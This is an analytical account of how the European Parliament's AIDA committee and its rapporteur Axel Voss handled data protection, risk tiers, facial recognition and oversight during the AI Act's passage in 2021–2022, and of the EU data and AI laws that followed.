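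Suppose the records show only which patients the doctors sent for a scan, and that they sent 60% of the men but 30% of equally ill women. The software learns to refer women half as often. Adding 900 women's records from hospitals with the same habit narrows the margin of error around the 30% from about 13 points to 3, but it doesn't remove the bias. To correct it, the hospital needs to find out which patients were ill, and it needs to know each patient's sex to detect the gap.

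Voss's argument is strongest as a case for access to the particular personal details needed to check a system, more than for a larger volume of data. The AI Act proposal already included a narrow exception for this, which would let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. By November, Voss was less confident that data could solve the problem. His draft still blamed "overly strict data protection provisions" for some small training sets, but its next paragraph questioned whether more diverse data could remove biases rooted in society.

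### What reached the draft and the committee's report

The working paper on the data hearing, published in November, almost certainly came too late to inform Voss's draft, which is dated 2 November. Voss could have used the testimony itself, since he attended the hearing and had almost five weeks to draw on what he heard. The committee had months to add the paper to its sources before the vote in March 2022. The European Parliament's April 2022 version, which went to plenary, lists new sources from as late as January 2022, but not this paper.

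The data chapter has only one paragraph in the official draft but eighteen in Voss's longer version of the European Parliament (2021) draft. In the longer version, he asked member states to implement the Open Data Directive quickly and publish high-value datasets free of charge, much as Palmetshofer had wanted. He also described data trusts and personal information management systems as promising, which resembles Specht-Riemenschneider's proposal. But in the same sentence he recommended "certifications for truly high risk applications", a phrase almost identical to one in the working paper from the March hearing, which Voss did cite. At least part of the sentence therefore probably predates the data hearing, and he could have found data trusts elsewhere too. Verhulst's data collaboratives appear in neither Voss's data chapter nor the committee's.

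Voss's boldest proposal was to revise the GDPR. He wanted to replace or reinterpret some of its key concepts, including purpose limitation, informed consent and data minimisation (the rule that organisations may process only the personal data they need). In place of data minimisation he suggested "data sovereignty", under which users would decide for themselves what happens to their data. This is close to what Wieczorek and Markl had asked for, but Voss had called the GDPR a hurdle at the same hearing, so he didn't need to get the idea from them. When members debated amendments on 13 January 2022, the political groups disagreed about how the AI Act should fit with the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination*. The committee's report shows that Voss lost most of this argument:

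| Subject | Voss, November 2021 | Committee's report, spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The GDPR | Limited revision of key concepts | Uniform application of the existing law |
| Health research | GDPR limits cause uncertainty and delay | Efficient, uniform application of the GDPR would help |
| Small training sets | Strict data protection can be a cause | Data protection no longer named as a cause |
| EU guidance of 2014 on anonymisation | "insufficient in practice" | "a useful overview" |
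| Data sharing between companies | Voluntary, encouraged by subsidies or tax breaks | Voluntary, with a warning that small firms may lack bargaining power |

The committee kept some of his practical complaints. It acknowledged that AI companies often prefer not to share data because they cannot tell whether it is sufficiently anonymous, and it asked data-protection authorities for a checklist. It also kept his warning that modern AI can re-identify people in anonymised data. The two points are in tension, because a checklist cannot give companies much certainty if anonymisation itself is unreliable.

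The committee dropped Voss's doubts about diverse datasets and wrote that one of the most efficient remedies for bias is to make as much *non-personal* data as possible available for training. That is hard to defend as a general rule. Data about machines or the weather contains no information about how software treats women. More anonymised patient records would help in the first version of the hospital example but not in the second. Elsewhere in the report, the committee was more careful, noting that even a tested system may produce biased results in a setting that differs from its training data. This resembles Galdón's point about reuse, although there is no documented link between the two.

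The committee also differed from Chander on market power. She feared that a push for more data would entrench the big companies, while the committee thought barriers to data sharing entrenched them. Both can be true, depending on who has to share with whom. Requiring a large platform to open its data to smaller rivals reduces its advantage, but a general permission to reuse data favours whoever has the most computing power.

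### The laws that followed

Parliament and the Council adopted the Data Governance Act in May 2022, and it has applied since September 2023. It sets conditions for reusing protected public-sector data and bars data intermediaries from using the data they pass on for their own purposes. These intermediaries are close to Specht-Riemenschneider's trustee, but the Act gives researchers no general right of access. The sector-specific rules she wanted for health came in 2025 with the European Health Data Space law, which will let researchers apply to use health records in secure conditions.

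The Data Act became law in December 2023 and has applied since September 2025. It gives users of connected products, such as cars and tractors, the right to obtain the data those products generate and have it passed to another company. The largest platforms cannot receive data this way, which partly addresses Chander's concern. Public bodies can also require companies to hand over data in exceptional situations such as emergencies.

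Verhulst (2024) continued his argument in *Unlocking the Potential of Data*, which addressed the German parliament on the responsible reuse of data and unequal access to it. In a March 2026 essay for the think tank CEPS, Verhulst (2026) argued that the most important scientific infrastructure of the coming decade may be "not computational but institutional", meaning governance, stewardship and intermediaries.

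The Commission returned to the GDPR dispute on 19 November 2025 with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It proposed to narrow the definition of personal data and to confirm that companies may rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for training AI on personal data. It also proposed to merge the Data Governance Act and the Open Data Directive into the Data Act and to lighten the rules for data intermediaries. It did not propose to abolish purpose limitation. At the start of 2026 the package was still a proposal and needed the agreement of both Parliament and the Council to become law.

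## Regulation by risk: the AI Act proposal before the committee

The AI Act proposal regulated the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. Vestager described the proposal as a pyramid with four levels when she presented it on 21 April 2021 (*Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*).

### The four tiers

The proposal added no duties for uses in the lowest tier, minimal risk, such as spam filters or software that reduces waste in a factory. In the next tier, limited risk, people must know that they are dealing with a machine, such as a chatbot that books tickets.

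High-risk uses include sorting job applications, deciding who gets a mortgage, and controlling medical devices. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, would have five duties:

- use high-quality data, so that the results are not biased
- document how the system works, so that authorities can check it
- give users enough information to understand it
- make human oversight possible
- meet high standards of accuracy and cybersecurity

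The banned uses are at the top. Vestager's examples were a talking toy that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous and a social score that lowers a citizen's standing for paying rent late. She said such a score could also affect how banks treat a credit request, but the proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. A company that broke a ban could be fined up to 6% of its yearly global turnover.

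Under the proposal, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk however well it works, because recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. Before selling it, a company has to check its training data for bias, write the documentation and give recruiters a way to override the ranking. The company then assesses its own compliance, as it would for most listed uses. The "user" who receives the instructions is the employer. A rejected applicant, who has the most to lose, gets no right to complain. If the company adds a chatbot that tells applicants where to park, it only has to tell them that they are talking to a machine.

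The proposal also provided for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company could develop and test a system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. Small firms would have priority. The law would still apply in a sandbox, and participants would remain liable for any harm they caused.

### What witnesses asked for in March

The experts at the competitiveness hearing on 23 March had not yet seen the proposal. According to Science|Business' *Call for a 'CERN for AI' as Parliament hears warnings on risk* (2021), Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum told members that "companies fear the regulation" and that the US was choosing voluntary guidelines, shaped partly by industry. Kristi Talving, from the Estonian economics ministry, argued that most companies were small or medium-sized and needed to be able to grow. Khalil Rouhana of the Commission promised them "proportionate"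 rules.

The argument about small firms is partly right, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. In its memorandum to the proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. A company that sells the same system to a hundred customers can spread much of that cost among them, which a start-up with one customer can't do. But the costs apply only to high-risk systems, which most small firms would never build.

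Witnesses also wanted legal certainty. According to the European Parliament's working paper on the hearing, large companies will not risk their research budgets without it, and uncertainty either kills innovation or lets it "flourish in uncontrolled ways". Legal certainty is different from light regulation, because a strict ban can be clear, while the flexible rules that the liberal member Nicola Beer wanted could leave companies unsure what an authority will accept.

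The proposal made codes of conduct voluntary and intended them mainly for systems outside the high-risk tier. One participant at the hearing suggested making them mandatory, so that investors would realise that AI start-ups cannot compete globally without ethics. If start-ups did need ethics to compete, investors would have a good reason to insist on it without a law. A better argument for mandatory codes is that customers often cannot tell whether an AI system is trustworthy, so careless firms can undercut careful ones unless everyone has to meet the same minimum.

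The working paper also warns that replacing "slow-thinking humans with fast-thinking machines" may mean partly losing control over the outcome. Neither the working paper nor the European Parliament's press release attributes this warning to anyone. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, is the obvious guess, but the warning is not among the remarks that Science|Business reports from him.

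### Tallinn's distinction between people and objects

Tallinn did say that the EU should "differentiate AI dealing with people and AI dealing with objects". The working paper has the same distinction in nearly the same words, so he was very probably its source. The idea is attractive because software that sorts scrap metal cannot discriminate against the metal or invade its privacy. It works less well on harder cases:

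| System | What it deals with | Tier in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reduces factory waste | Objects | Minimal risk |
| Safety control for a power grid | Objects | High risk |
| Self-driving car | Objects, but with people in and around it | High risk |
| Spam filter | People's messages | Minimal risk |
| Ticket-booking chatbot | People | Limited risk |
| Software that ranks job applicants | People | High risk |

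(The self-driving car is Vestager's example. In practice, the proposal left most of the rules for cars to the EU's vehicle-safety laws.)

Both of Tallinn's categories contain harmless and dangerous systems, so his distinction could not replace the risk tiers. A law that regulated only AI dealing with people would cover spam filters but not the AI that runs a power grid. The distinction is more useful for explaining why a system is dangerous. Failures in AI that controls objects mainly threaten safety, while AI that judges people can violate their rights even when it works as intended. The proposal's two routes into the high-risk tier roughly match this distinction. One covered safety components of products that already needed outside checks, and the other listed uses, most of them decisions about people. Tallinn's remark is very unlikely to explain the resemblance, since the Commission had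 been working on its approach for three years.

Neither scheme suits a general-purpose model, which might both answer customer complaints and write control software for a water pump. The proposal classified a system by the purpose its provider intended, and such a model has no single purpose. Parliament and the Council later added separate duties for these models. In his November 2021 draft for the European Parliament, Voss still wrote that AI could solve tasks only in "domain-specific niches", but large language models soon made that description obsolete. Tallinn had complained in March that people who worried about present AI and people who thought about future AI were not working together enough.

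### Facial recognition

Sebastian Wieczorek of SAP wanted Europe to support privacy-sensitive AI, including facial recognition. The reason given in the working paper is that such applications will otherwise be developed outside the EU "without proper regulatory oversight". But EU law applies to any system sold in the EU, wherever it was built, so Europe could still regulate those systems if it stayed out of developing them, though it would lose expertise and business.

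The proposal distinguished between uses of face recognition. Vestager saw no problem with it at border controls or as a form of signature. Remote identification, which screens many people at once, was always high-risk. The proposal banned police in principle from using it in real time in public places, with narrow exceptions such as the search for a missing child. The ban did not cover police searches of recorded footage.

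Voss's draft was much more favourable to biometric technology. It praised its use for identifying trafficking victims, keeping children away from pornography, penalising illegal parking and preventing welfare fraud. These tasks differ greatly, since checking that someone is an adult doesn't require identifying them, and few people would accept live face scanning to enforce parking rules. Voss also recommended that police use "real-time facial recognition in select locations" against serious crime. Less than four weeks earlier, Parliament had called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people, with an exception for victims of crime. The draft listed that resolution among its sources.

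He objected to the bans because policymakers often propose them without first analysing whether they are necessary and proportionate. That demand is fair, but it applies equally to permitting the technology, and the draft contains no such analysis for the police use it recommends. The resolution Parliament adopted in May 2022 had a different emphasis. According to Parliament's official summary, members asked the Commission and member states to avoid funding mass surveillance and social scoring.

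### Vestager and the members

Vestager argued that Europe would get the benefits of AI only if people trusted it, and that the law's rules would create this trust. The draft report offers some evidence against this. It says that only 7% of EU companies were using AI, and lists legal uncertainty, poor infrastructure and a lack of skills as the barriers common to all six of its case studies. Public distrust is not on the list, although Voss says elsewhere that trustworthiness will decide whether the market accepts a product. Clear rules could still reduce the legal uncertainty.

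She defended the proposal before AIDA and the Internal Market Committee (IMCO) on 2 June. The European Parliament's *Zápisnica zo schôdze, ktorá sa konala v stredu 2. júna 2021* (2021), the Slovak edition of the minutes, names the members who questioned her but not what they asked, and does not list Voss as present. The press release, which IEU Monitoring reposted with a link to the recording, says only that members wanted the rules to guarantee transparency, safety and human oversight, but quotes the two chairs at more length. Anna Cavazzini, the German Green who chaired IMCO, wanted to prevent different national rules from fragmenting the single market, and called for "tough enforcement" to prevent discrimination. Tudorache wanted stronger protection of rights and fewer unnecessary burdens on companies. In April, IEU Monitoring had reported him calling for less burden but saying that protecting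 citizens, including from AI used by the state, was even more important.

On 6 September, Vestager spoke mostly about other digital laws. Mangin's *Targeted online advertising, Margrethe Vestager seeks balance between large platforms and small* reports that she wanted to work with the United States on "inclusive, safe and sustainable" AI and said that the EU would "have to align ourselves with our counterparts". She did not explain what this would mean for the AI Act, and the US had no comparable law. SwissCore's *Stony road towards an AI Regulation*, an undated account that appears to describe the same session, adds that she considered the Act closely connected with the bills on digital services and digital markets.

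Much more is known about what members said at two other hearings, on data (30 September) and on AI and bias (30 November). In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) analysed 42 statements by members from AIDA's verbatim transcripts, using eleven codes grouped under risk, bias and regulation. Her method, critical discourse analysis, examines how speakers use language to frame an issue and exercise power. She found that members saw AI as both a risk and a source of innovation, distrusted its decisions and generally wanted human oversight. But they had not defined terms such as "fairness" or settled whether designers, operators or regulators should be accountable.

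Some questions concerned central parts of the proposal. Alessandra Basso, of the far-right ID group, warned that relying on "self-checks" for facial recognition would give the technology's providers great power. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked whether some decisions should exclude algorithms altogether, even with a human overseeing them. Such an exclusion would have turned some high-risk uses into banned ones.

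Chiappetta's claim that some members considered AI sentient is much less convincing. Her main example is Gilles Lebreton of ID, who asked whether AI could now create "its own selection criteria". Machine-learning systems find criteria in their training data that no programmer wrote down, so his question was sensible and had nothing to do with consciousness. She also chose the two hearings because they dealt with bias, so they cannot show how important members thought bias was compared with other topics, such as investment. She acknowledges that party positions shape what members ask. She writes that members added the November hearing in response to expert input, which would mean the experts influenced the committee's work, but she cites no document for this.

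### Which committee would write the law

IMCO initially led on the AI Act because the Commission had written it much like a product-safety law, with common requirements for goods sold across the single market. But the Act also covered police, courts and border control, which fall under the civil liberties committee (LIBE). According to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021), Parliament had still not started negotiating by mid-October because several committees objected to IMCO leading alone. An attempt to resolve the dispute seemed only to have revived it.

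In December 2021, the leaders of the political groups gave the Act to IMCO and LIBE jointly. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, became co-rapporteur for IMCO, and Tudorache, who also sat on LIBE, became co-rapporteur for that committee. AIDA could not appoint him, though chairing it presumably strengthened his claim. Voss wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion on the Act, Eva Maydell wrote the industry committee's, and Marcel Kolaja wrote the culture committee's. Benifei, Maydell and Kolaja had all questioned Vestager on 2 June. Several of the people who negotiated the law had therefore already spent months discussing AI in AIDA or taken part in its joint session.

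Voss's draft proposed a more drastic remedy for such disputes, an ad hoc digital committee with legislative powers. In the law-making recommendations of its report for the European Parliament, the AIDA committee only asked the EU institutions to handle "internal competence conflicts" better.

### From Voss's draft to the committee's report

Voss accepted regulation by risk but wanted less of it than the Commission had proposed. "The majority of AI applications are risk-free", he said in the European Parliament's press release on his draft. Vestager had said much the same about the bottom of her pyramid, so their real disagreement was over how to treat everything above it. The committee moved closer to her position:

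| Subject | Voss's draft, November 2021 | Committee's report, spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk uses | Companies regulate themselves | Transparency duties in many cases |
| Sales between businesses | Small firms would benefit from an exemption | Law may have to protect small firms from dominant ones |
| Checks on systems | Self-assessment, market surveillance and later enforcement are enough | Outside assessments as well |
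| Data "complete and free of errors" | Revisit the requirement | Error-free data is nearly impossible, but no call to revisit |
| Supervision | A European AI Board, not a new agency | Consistent EU-wide enforcement, with no body named |

The exemption for sales between businesses would have left a large gap in the law. Businesses sell each other software that ranks job applicants, for example, and this software can harm the applicants. Voss's objection about data was stronger. No large dataset is free of errors, and the final Act requires data to be error-free only "to the best extent possible". Many others had made the same objection, so the change is not evidence of his influence.

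The committee was sometimes inconsistent. It accepted that explaining an AI system may not be possible in every case, but three paragraphs later, in a passage on high-risk AI, it said that a system's output and reasoning should "always be comprehensible by humans". It largely kept Voss's ideas on liability, with strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk systems and a presumption of fault for the rest.

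Amendments can show where some of the new wording came from. In the European Parliament's collection, several Social Democrats ask for a European AI agency, while Andrus Ansip and other liberals "strongly" prefer a board. Five Social Democrats signed amendments for both an agency and a board. The committee avoided the choice by naming neither. It adopted a sentence calling for "consistent EU-wide coordination, implementation and enforcement" of "AI-related legislation". The first phrase comes from the start of the liberals' amendment, and the second from an amendment by Benifei and other Social Democrats. These matches are much stronger evidence of origin than anything linking the paragraph to a witness.

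The same is true of sandboxes, which both the March working paper and the Commission's proposal had suggested. Voss and the Greens then tabled almost identical descriptions of sandboxes "outside the strict application of regulatory rules", where developers could "challenge existing legislation". The Greens' version is shorter and probably an edited copy of text that Voss had already published. The committee kept most of their description but deleted both quoted phrases, which brought its sandboxes closer to the Commission's. Voss had also argued that relying on courts and regulators after the event would "only scratch the surface", but the committee asked for a special focus on such enforcement, alongside checks in advance.

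The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, they would apply by December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
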